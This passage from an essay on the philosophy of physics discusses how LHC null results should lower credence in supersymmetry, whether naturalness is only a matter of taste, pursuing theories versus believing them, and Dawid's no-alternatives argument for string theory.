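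Partners might also have escaped detection because the lightest one decays inside the detector, leaving no missing momentum. Experimenters have tested several versions of this idea. *Search for new physics using single-lepton events with high multiplicities of jets* (2026), a CMS analysis, did not require missing momentum and still excluded gluinos up to 1,890 GeV. *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (2026) used thirteen ATLAS searches and found limits of 2,200 to 2,600 GeV for several gluino models in which the lightest partner has different lifetimes.

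The newest data also show little sign of supersymmetry. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (2026), another ATLAS analysis, found slightly more collisions than expected, but the excess was small enough to be chance. The search excluded top squarks with masses up to about 1,060 GeV using only events with two electrons or muons.

The main gap in the LHC's searches is the higgsino. Its mass affects the Higgs boson's mass more directly than any other partner's does, so a natural theory needs it to be light, but the LHC rarely makes higgsinos and they can be very hard to detect. The limits on its mass depend heavily on the assumptions. *What has the LHC told us about the electroweakino sector* (2026) describes an ATLAS search that excludes higgsinos from 130 to 940 GeV if they always decay by giving off a Higgs boson, while the limit for higgsinos that make up the dark matter is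 still close to 200 GeV. The LHC has therefore ruled out the versions of natural supersymmetry that are easy to detect, but not every version.

### What finding nothing should do to belief

Suppose that before the LHC started, a physicist gave supersymmetry a credence of 50%. Suppose also that she thought that if it was true, there was an 80% chance that partners were within the LHC's reach. If the LHC finds none, the theory has done something to which it gave only a 20% chance, whereas finding nothing was certain if the theory was false. By Bayes' rule:

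odds after = (1 / 1) × (0.2 / 1) = 1 to 5

Her credence should fall to 1/6, or about 17%. A physicist who had put the probability of partners within reach at only 20% should drop from 50% to about 44%. How much the null result matters therefore depends on what people actually expected beforehand, so it is worth arguing about whether Kane's prediction was typical.

The physicist can easily avoid this loss of confidence without noticing. After the null result, she may say that the partners must be a bit heavier than she thought, and that the next machine has an 80% chance of finding them. If she also returns to a credence of 50%, she can repeat this after every null result and never become less confident.

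Her mistake is to treat supersymmetry with heavier partners as a new theory, when it was part of the old one. At the start she gave 50% × 20% = 10% of her credence to supersymmetry with partners out of the LHC's reach. When the LHC finds nothing, her credence in that version rises from 10% to 17%, because some of its competitors have been ruled out. The result seems encouraging to someone who thinks only about the surviving version, but her credence in supersymmetry as a whole has fallen from 50% to 17%, because the LHC has ruled out the version she thought most likely.

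She can reasonably expect heavier partners after a null result, as long as she takes the probability from what she had already set aside. Suppose she had split her original 20% evenly between partners within reach of the next collider and partners beyond it. Finding nothing there either should then halve the odds again, to 1 to 10, or about 9%.

How physicists actually behaved is harder to judge, because few published numbers. There are signs that their predictions shifted. Hossenfelder notes in *Nautilus* that Kane was arguing for another collider in 2019, on grounds similar to those that had led people to expect partners at the LHC. Greco writes that as the limits on the classic versions rise, other variations "become increasingly interesting". That is a good reason to search for them, and they may have become more probable relative to the classic versions. But it would be a mistake to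 conclude that they have gained nearly as much relative to everything else.

This should also temper what we expect to learn from the LHC's coming upgrade, which will collect about twenty times as much data as the run of 2015 to 2018. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing LZ-Motivated TeV Higgsino Dark Matter through Heavier Sparticles at LHC*, studied a scenario with a 1,100 GeV higgsino, where the present limit on gluinos is about 2,210 GeV. They expect the upgrade to raise that limit only to between 2,450 and 2,600 GeV. If our physicist thinks there is a 5% chance of finding partners in such a narrow extra range, another null result should lower her credence only from about 17% to 16%, so it wouldn't be a second major defeat for supersymmetry.

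### Is naturalness only a matter of taste?

Hossenfelder treats naturalness as only a criterion of beauty. She argues that if physicists can't say exactly when a theory becomes too unnatural, then being unnatural isn't a problem for a theory. That doesn't follow, because a concept can have clear cases without an exact boundary, as the concept of a heap does. But she is right that naturalness is hard to quantify.

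The minimal supersymmetric theory gives a nice example. The square of the Z boson's mass is approximately twice the difference between a term that depends on the other partners and μ², where μ is roughly the higgsino's mass. If we treat μ as the basic parameter, the Barbieri–Giudice sensitivity is 4μ²/*m*², with *m* the mass of the Z boson. If we treat μ² as basic, the sensitivity is half as large. For a higgsino of 300 GeV:

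with μ as basic: 4 × (300 / 91)² ≈ 43

with μ² as basic: 2 × (300 / 91)² ≈ 22

With a threshold of 30, the theory fails one way and passes the other, though nothing about the world has changed.

Profumo accepts this criticism of the numbers but thinks Hossenfelder rejects too much. He regards the form of the relation between parameter and result as objective. It may be a power law, an exponential, or a resonance, where the result rises sharply only when the parameter is very close to a special value. Squaring the parameter changes the sensitivity of a power law, but the relation is still a power law. The distinction is real and shows how delicate a theory is. But physicists expected new particles because they thought delicate theories were improbable, and the distinction doesn't establish that.

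Profumo also distinguishes two other ideas from the numbers. One comes from the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who in 1980 called a small parameter natural if setting it to zero would give the theory more symmetry. The electron's mass is natural in this sense because the theory would have an extra symmetry if it were zero. As a result, every correction to the mass is proportional to the mass itself, and a small mass stays small. The Higgs boson's mass has no such protection in the Standard Model.

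The philosopher Porter Williams gives probably the best defence of naturalness. He takes it to mean that physics at one scale should not depend delicately on the details at a much smaller scale. An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe without knowing anything about quarks, and science would be nearly impossible if such independence weren't common. The same expectation is built into how physicists use quantum field theory. The Higgs mass seems to violate it, because a tiny change in physics at 10¹⁶ GeV would alter the Higgs mass enormously. If Williams is right, the LHC's failure to find supersymmetric particles is a surprising discovery about how the scales of nature fit together, rather than a disappointment for people with a certain taste.

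The expectation has had some success. In the 1930s Victor Weisskopf showed that the positron largely cancels the huge contribution that the electron's electric field would otherwise make to the electron's mass. Supersymmetry was supposed to produce a very similar cancellation. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the undiscovered charm quark at about 1.5 GeV, partly by working out how heavy it could be before a small measured quantity would need an unexplained cancellation. Experimenters found particles containing the quark within months, and the estimate was about right.

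The energy of empty space, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, is evidence on the other side. Estimates can exceed the observed value by a factor of 10¹²⁰, and nobody has found new particles that remove the discrepancy. Profumo replies that Williams's argument doesn't apply here because this case involves gravity, and we lack a theory of gravity at the relevant scales. That may be so, but an exception this large should have made people less sure about the Higgs boson.

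Supersymmetry can also be defended on grounds that don't depend on finding any partner particles. Butterfield says that one might study it as "an invaluable tool" for understanding quantum field theories in general. In 1994, for instance, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten used supersymmetry to solve exactly a theory in which particles become permanently trapped together, as quarks are. No one can yet do this for the real strong force. Such work is valuable whether or not nature is supersymmetric, so its success isn't evidence that nature is.

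### Did beauty fail, or one assumption?

The 80% in the calculation came from naturalness. The symmetry alone gave no reason to expect partners at 1,000 GeV rather than at 10¹⁵ GeV. So the LHC has mainly tested the physical assumption that something near the Higgs boson's mass keeps the Higgs light. The null result counts against every theory built on that assumption, including several that hardly anyone called beautiful, such as theories with extra dimensions of space or with a Higgs boson made of smaller pieces. Physicists worked on those enthusiastically too, which suggests that many wanted to solve the Higgs problem at least as much as they wanted an elegant theory.

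I don't think this clears beauty altogether.

Admiration for the symmetry presumably helped raise physicists' initial confidence, and we can't tell from the null results how much of that confidence was justified. Natural supersymmetry has also not failed as badly as its critics sometimes suggest. If top squarks have masses at today's limit, the rough rule above gives a remaining cancellation of about 1 part in 100, whereas the Standard Model seemed to need one of 28 digits. Keith Olive, one of the physicists Hossenfelder interviewed, accepted that there is now some fine-tuning and asked, "How bad is the fine-tuning?" People who can accept a one-in-a-hundred coincidence have less reason to give up on the theory than Kane's prediction implied.

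A recent observation shows how the symmetry could hold without naturalness. LZ is a dark matter detector containing 10 tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. In September 2026, SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reported that the detector had recorded a single collision that is very hard to explain by ordinary radioactivity or other known causes. Allowing for the number of models the team tried, known causes would produce a result this striking about once in 200 times. The team's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, said, "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter."

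Freese and Theodosopoulos (2026), in *Higgsino Dark Matter Interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV Nuclear-Recoil Event*, suggest that the event was a higgsino of about 1,100 GeV hitting a xenon nucleus. Higgsinos would need that mass to leave the right amount of dark matter in the universe, so the mass wasn't chosen to fit the event. The weak force also fixes how strongly higgsinos interact, so the main thing left to adjust is a tiny difference in mass between two kinds of higgsino. But the difference needed to explain the event implies that some of the other partners have masses of around 10 million GeV, and the paper acknowledges that this brings fine-tuning back.

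Fan and Reece (2026), in *Higgsino Above the Sea of Fog*, reach a similar conclusion, with most of the partners at 1 to 10 million GeV. The lines for the force strengths would then cross at about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ and 9.3 × 10¹⁵ GeV, a worse match than with light partners but a far better one than in the Standard Model. They also argue that the usual correction for trying many models is too harsh when one of them is especially compelling. This argument relies on the theory's appeal, and it has some force because physicists had proposed higgsino dark matter long before the event. But by October, Wang and colleagues could cite about fifty papers that explained the same collision, many of them with quite different particles.

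Data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, also count against the higgsino explanation. Higgsinos caught by the sun should annihilate one another and produce neutrinos, and Wang and colleagues report that ten years of data disfavour the simplest version of the explanation. It can survive if a neighbouring galaxy has supplied some unusually fast dark matter and the masses of several partner particles are related in just the right way, but this would add a delicate adjustment to a theory that began by removing one.

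If more collisions confirmed the higgsino, supersymmetry would be true, and by the rough rule the remaining cancellation would be 1 part in 64 million or worse. Physicists would have been right to trust the symmetry, but those who relied on naturalness to decide where to look would have been wrong by a factor of about a thousand in mass.

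## Believing an untested theory or only working on it

The physicist whose credence in supersymmetry fell to 17% might still sensibly spend the next ten years working on it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) from pursuing it (working on it). He thought scientists often pursue theories that are plainly "less worthy of belief" than their rivals. Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* that some of them have to, because a new theory usually has less evidence behind it than the one it might replace. If everyone worked only on the best-supported theories, no new theory could catch up.

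Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when most researchers blamed stomach acid. Other doctors had little reason to believe them at first but good reason to test the idea, which turned out to be right. A theory can also deserve belief but little further work. Fischer contrasts the double helix, which started a new field, with David Hilbert's work on one branch of algebra, which solved that branch's main problem and more or less ended research in it.

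### What a 2% chance is worth

Suppose that we measure costs and benefits in years of a physicist's work. A theory has a credence of 2%. If it is true, five years of work has an even chance of showing this, and success would be worth 1,000 years of ordinary research. The expected gain is then:

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 = 5 years

So the work is worth doing even though the theory is almost certainly false. It would not be worth doing if it took twenty years or if a decisive test were infeasible. If the chance of showing that a true theory is true were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, the expected benefit would be only a fifth of a year.

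This sum leaves out what the same people could have done instead. Suppose that 100 physicists can divide themselves between a popular theory, with a credence of 10%, and a neglected rival, with a credence of 2%. If *n* people working on a true theory have a chance of *n*/(*n* + 20) of establishing it, each extra person adds a little less than the one before. The group's chance of success is:

everyone on the popular theory: 10% × 100/120 ≈ 8.3%

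80 on the popular theory, 20 on the rival: 10% × 80/100 + 2% × 20/40 = 9%

A group of a hundred physicists does better if twenty of them work on a theory that all of them consider five times less likely than its rival. Choosing the more beautiful theory may not harm any one physicist, but the group does worse if everyone chooses the same way.

In practice nobody knows these numbers. Fischer discusses the philosopher Jamie Shaw, who looked at studies comparing reviewers' scores for papers and research proposals with their later success. The scores had some predictive value for up to about five years, but none after that. Shaw concludes that choosing between proposals in basic research, where nobody needs the answer by a certain date, is a matter of taste. Fischer thinks basic research does have deadlines. For instance, if particle physicists build nothing after the LHC, young experimenters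 will have no machine to learn on. Both views give a field some reason not to put all its resources into one programme.

Beauty is a better reason to work on a theory than to believe it. Fischer cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who counts simplicity, scope and potential explanatory power as reasons to pursue a theory, and agreement with observation and consistency as more relevant to accepting it. Beauty may also make people work harder. The philosopher Will Fleisher imagines a scientist, Sammy, who is more productive when she eats sandwiches, and who chooses between two equally good theories by joining the lab nearer the sandwich shop. Fleisher thinks this is too weak to count as a proper reason. Fischer replies that it could count if the effect were large enough, but that it would be odd to call the theory itself more worthy of pursuit. A physicist's love for a theory may work partly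 like Sammy's sandwiches. It gets more research done, which is a benefit, but it would do the same for a false theory.

The philosopher Richard Dawid doubts that questions of strategy can replace questions of belief. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) argues that the strongest reason to work on a theory is that it is likely to be viable, meaning that its predictions will agree with all the data anyone could collect within a certain range, such as up to a given energy. He adds that physicists want to know how probable a theory is for its own sake, just as it is worth knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs. He is right that credence matters, since doubling it in the first sum would double the expected benefit. But high stakes can make up for low credence, so someone can be strongly committed to working on a theory without trusting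 it much.

### String theory

String theory is the best-known theory that physicists have trusted without being able to test. It describes gravity together with the other forces, and its distinctive effects should appear directly only at enormous energies. Butterfield repeats Hossenfelder's estimate that an accelerator of the current design would have to be about the size of the Milky Way to reach those energies. The theory is also unfinished. Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026) write in *That Damned Equation* that both experimental confirmation and mathematical rigour remain elusive in quantum gravity, the search for a quantum theory of gravity.

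John Schwarz kept working on string theory in the late 1970s, when hardly anyone else did, because he thought its beauty "had to be pointing to something deep". His work is an excellent example of pursuing an untested theory, but his remark is about the theory's truth. Edward Witten, probably the most influential string theorist, went further. Scientific American's *How Physics Lost Its Way* quotes him as saying that "good wrong ideas are extremely scarce" and that none had ever come close to the majesty of string theory. In 2014 he was still confident that the theory was on the right track. But Kragh has compared string theory to Kelvin's vortex atoms, which were a good wrong idea.

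In the 1980s many string theorists hoped that the theory would also be inevitable. If mathematical consistency allowed only one theory, and that theory allowed only one kind of world, physicists could calculate the masses of the particles instead of measuring them. This hope has faded. String theory needs extra dimensions of space, which would have to be curled up too small for us to notice. They can curl up in many ways, and each stable arrangement, or ground state, gives a universe with its own particles and forces. Branahl gives the usual estimate of about 10⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. In 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated about 10²⁷²'⁰⁰⁰ for a single shape of the extra dimensions.

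The underlying theory may still be unique, so its admirers still have some reason to favor it. But because it allows so many different worlds, the fact that it allows ours is only weak evidence for it, unless someone can show that most of its ground states resemble ours or find a feature that they all share.

String theorists now tend to cite technical results instead of the theory's beauty. One of these, Butterfield notes, is a way to improve the behaviour of gravity at very short distances, where ordinary calculations give infinities. Their public claims have also become more modest. Dawid, in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, recalls that they were very confident in the 1990s, but physicists from rival programmes attacked this confidence in the early 2000s, and progress towards a complete theory then slowed. Many now say that the theory is worth pursuing rather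 than that it is probably correct.

Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, argues that much of the controversy over string theory comes from confusing the claim that it should be believed with the claim that it is worth working on. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also disagree about whether it is worth working on. *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-empirical Physics* describes the mathematician Peter Woit's objection to physicists pursuing string theory to the exclusion of other approaches. Woit and the string theorist Andrew Strominger largely agreed about the theory's characteristics, but not about whether they justified more work on it.

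### Trust without tests

Dawid himself still defends the stronger claim, that we can have good reasons to think an untested theory is probably viable. In his book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), he identified three arguments that string theorists use:

- No alternatives: physicists have looked hard for another theory that solves the same problem and haven't found one.
- Unexpected explanations: the theory turns out to explain things that nobody designed it to explain.
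- Past success: earlier theories in the same field, which physicists trusted for similar reasons, usually passed their tests later.

Dawid thinks that all three work by giving us reason to believe the theory has few possible rivals, including ones nobody has thought of. If there are no rivals, physicists can't find any. If there are few, a theory that fits the existing data is more likely to be the right one, which would explain why earlier theories did well. The link with unexpected explanations is less obvious. Suppose a field has twenty problems but only two possible theories. If those theories solve all the problems between them, each must solve ten on average, so a theory invented for one problem will probably solve others too. If there were thousands of possible theories, we would have no reason to expect this.

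Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first argument into a theorem. They ask whether the failure to find a rival makes it more probable that a theory is empirically adequate, in the strict sense that it agrees with all observations, past and future. The theory doesn't predict this failure, since string theory implies nothing about how clever physicists are. The link has to go through the number of rivals that exist. A rival must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. A theory that merely changes the value of a parameter doesn't count as a new one. They make five assumptions:

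1. Once we know how many rivals exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of rivals is independent of the difficulty of the problem, which here includes the limits of scientists' abilities and equipment.
3. If the difficulty stays the same, more rivals never make failure more likely. If the number of rivals stays the same, greater difficulty never makes failure less likely.
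4. More rivals never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two numbers of rivals, both of which we consider possible, such that the smaller one makes the theory more likely to be adequate and also, at some level of difficulty, makes failure more likely.

Let *y*ₖ be the probability that exactly *k* rivals exist. If they do, let *t*ₖ be the probability that the theory is adequate, and *f*ₖ the probability that scientists fail to find a rival, averaged over all levels of difficulty. Then:

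P(adequate and failure) − P(adequate) × P(failure) = ½ Σ *y*ᵢ*y*ₖ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢ − *f*ₖ)

The sum covers every pair of numbers *i* and *k*. If *i* is smaller than *k*, neither bracket can be negative, and if *i* is larger, neither can be positive. So no term is negative, and by the fifth assumption at least one is positive. The left side is therefore positive, so failure to find a rival raises the theory's probability.

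The result holds even if there might be infinitely many rivals, as long as we aren't certain there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version without the second assumption.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem doesn't determine how far the probability rises. Suppose that the theory has either no rivals or ten, with equal probability, and that it has a 90% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10% chance if there are ten. Our credence in the theory starts at 50%. If physicists would find at least one of ten existing rivals 80% of the time, their failure to find any raises our credence to about 77%. If the problem is so hard that they would find one only 10% of the time, it rises to just 52%.

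Usually we don't know how hard the problem is. If we consider these two levels of difficulty equally likely, the failure raises our credence in the theory from 50% to 62%, and in the problem being the hard one from 50% to 61%. Dawid and his colleagues accept that failure can be better evidence of difficulty than of the theory's adequacy. The philosopher Menon, in *Joint Stockholm-Uppsala seminar in the philosophy of science*, objects that Dawid hasn't shown the increase to be more than negligible. Dawid replies, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the starting probabilities needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful field. The no-alternatives argument therefore depends heavily on the field's record.

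Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, attacks the fourth and fifth assumptions, asking why a theory should become more probable when it has fewer rivals. The counterexample has ten theories, each with a probability of 10%, and five of them imply some background hypothesis. If we rule out one of those five, the background hypothesis becomes less probable, and van Basshuysen calculates that the probability of each of the other four falls to about 9.9%. But this calculation counts the loss of the theory twice, once in lowering the probability of the background hypothesis and again in removing the theory from the list. If we apply Bayes' rule once, the probability of each of the nine remaining theories rises to 11.1%.

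Van Basshuysen makes a better point, that the number of rivals alone doesn't determine how probable a theory is. One strong rival can matter more than ten weak ones. Still, having a larger number of serious rivals usually makes a theory less probable, because the available probability is divided among them all.

The argument from unexpected explanations depends on what somebody expected. String theory began around 1970 as a theory of the strong force, and it contained an unwanted massless particle with two units of spin. In 1974 Schwarz and Joël Scherk proposed that this particle carries gravity. Finding gravity was astonishing to someone trying to describe nuclear particles. But physicists had already shown in the 1960s that a force carried by such a particle must behave much like gravity in general relativity. A theorist who knew this might have been surprised that string theory contained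 the particle, but not that the particle's force resembled gravity.

Black holes provide another example. In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to calculate the entropy of a special kind of black hole and got exactly the value that Hawking's formula gives. This was impressive because Hawking had reached the formula by a completely different route, but nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so the match is between two pieces of theory. Dawid also concedes that such a connection might come from a deeper link between the problems, in which case a rival theory could show it too.

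The argument from past success depends on which theories we include. Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass. Physicists trusted it long before they found the Higgs boson in 2012, largely because nothing else seemed to work. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) suggests that it is awkward to treat the Standard Model and general relativity as earlier cases of the same kind. Einstein's theory, for instance, had a serious rival in Nordström's. High-energy physicists also expected to find supersymmetric particles and didn't. Dawid could fairly answer that natural supersymmetry always had competitors, so the no-alternatives argument never applied to it, but each theory excluded this way leaves a shorter track record to argue from.

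Dawid thinks none of the three arguments is significant alone, but that they can make up for one another's weaknesses. Past success suggests that scientists in the field are good at finding rival theories when there are any. The new theory's unexpected explanations suggest that they understand it well enough for this record to apply. This is plausible, but all three arguments rely on reports from much the same group of people. If they misjudge what counts as a serious rival, the mistake could affect more than one argument.

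Dawid writes that the arguments for string theory "don't look weaker today than 25 years ago". But by his reasoning, another 25 years without a rival should have made them stronger, unless the slow progress mainly shows that the problem is hard.

### The Munich meeting

In December 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk published a protest in *Nature*. *A Theory with No Strings Attached* (Hossenfelder, 2018) quotes their warning against "breaking with centuries of philosophical tradition of defining scientific knowledge as empirical". They feared that theoretical physics would become a "no-man's-land" between mathematics, physics and philosophy. A year later, Dawid organized a conference in Munich called "Why trust a theory?", where physicists and philosophers argued about his proposal.

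Part of the disagreement was about the word "confirmed". Physicists often use it to mean that an experiment has settled the matter, while most philosophers of science mean only that the evidence has made the theory more probable. Dawid uses the word in the philosophers' sense. He says that nobody has ever conclusively confirmed a theory without empirical tests, and he expects this to remain true in fundamental physics. This answers the charge that he wants to abolish experiments, but not the worry that physicists will become too confident without them.

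The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory in which space comes in tiny indivisible pieces. According to Big Think, he told the meeting that hundreds of people work on alternatives to string theory and that string theory's popularity has sociological causes. David Gross, a Nobel laureate and string theorist, was offended. He replied that physicists had evaluated loop quantum gravity decades ago and that many didn't consider it a good approach.

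Both men knew loop quantum gravity existed, but they disagreed about whether it was good enough to count as an alternative. String theorists usually want a theory that covers all the forces, while some other approaches begin with gravity alone, so a strict enough requirement rules out most alternatives. More generally, Rovelli writes in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory has no alternatives "under suitable assumptions", which may be wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists thought that light waves had to travel through an invisible medium, because they assumed that a wave must be a wave in something.

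### How this differs from an appeal to beauty

Dawid argues from things that happened: physicists searched for rival theories and found none, a theory solved problems that nobody had built it to solve, and earlier theories passed their tests. He doesn't rely on beauty, and considers inferences from it "hopelessly vague and subjective". We have no clear way to measure elegance. Even if we had, he says, someone who argues only from a theory's own features must simply assume that theories with those features tend to succeed.

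This is an advantage, because other people can check whether such things happened. But the contrast isn't as sharp as Dawid makes it. Nobody has a reliable record of how beautiful theories have fared. If someone did, that record would also be an observation, and his argument from past success could then use beauty as one of the relevant features.

Taste can also enter Dawid's arguments unnoticed. Physicists who find a rival theory too ugly to develop will sincerely report that they know of no good alternative. Hossenfelder agrees that physicists must choose between theories before testing them, because they can't test everything. But she thinks the criteria they use are "mostly social and aesthetic", and doubts that these correct themselves. Profumo adds that Dawid's arguments are about whether the trust physicists already have in a theory is reasonable. They don't explain why physicists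 came to trust this kind of theory, and part of the reason may be that they found it beautiful.

### Some working rules

Someone who wants to act on a theory's beauty can take a few precautions against mistakes that scientists have actually made.

1. Write down which feature is beautiful, and date the note. Otherwise it is easy to decide after a theory fails that it was never very elegant, or after it succeeds that it always was. A specific note also keeps people from praising one version of a theory and testing another, as happened with exact and broken supersymmetry.

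2. List the rivals that are equally beautiful. Three elegant codes each gave the right number of amino acids, and anyone who knew only one of them would have been far too impressed.

3. Ask people with a different training. The famous physicists who welcomed wave mechanics had all learned to admire the same kind of physics. A string theorist could ask someone who studies solids or builds detectors, preferably without mentioning which famous people like the theory.

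4. State in advance what result would lower your credence, and by how much. This makes it harder to keep moving a prediction just out of reach, as some physicists did with supersymmetric particles. It is possible even without a bigger collider. If the failure to find a rival counts in favour of string theory, then finding a good one must count against it. Butterfield also mentions suggestions that none of the theory's ground states has a positive cosmological constant, which is the simplest explanation of the universe's accelerating expansion. If someone proved this, and astronomers became sure that the constant is positive, string theorists would have to give up the theory or find a mistake.

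5. Spread the effort over several programmes. In December 2015 data from the LHC hinted at a new particle. Physicists wrote about 500 papers on it in eight months, but it turned out to be a statistical fluctuation. Meanwhile, Hossenfelder complains, they neglected older problems such as what happens when someone measures a quantum system. Competition also makes Dawid's arguments more useful. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) holds that unexpected explanations give a theory stronger support when many competing theories exist, and a failure to find rivals means little if hardly anyone has looked.

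6. Set a date for review, so that a theory can't linger as vortex atoms did, and decide beforehand what period to look at. Fischer points out that particle physics looks stalled if we start in 2012 but very successful if we include the twentieth century, so anyone who picks the period afterwards can reach either verdict. The review should also allow for how many people worked on each theory, since a neglected one will make little progress whether or not it is promising.

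Scientists can follow the first four rules by themselves, but the last two depend largely on who pays them. As Dawid notes, a young physicist may join the most popular programme simply because it offers the best job prospects. Hossenfelder therefore wants funding agencies to rely less on two-year fellowships, because "short-term funding means short-term thinking". She also wants them to offer one- or two-year grants to scientists whose field has lost its promise, so that they can learn the basics of another.

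She advises scientists to learn about their own biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because they have already put so much into it) and the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with them. She suggests that science journalists, who already ask about industry funding, should also ask whether a scientist's next grant depends on the result just described. Butterfield endorses all these proposals. The retraining grants would probably help more than the warnings about bias, because a fifty-year-old string theorist who has come to doubt the theory may understand the sunk cost fallacy and still have no other way to earn a living in physics.
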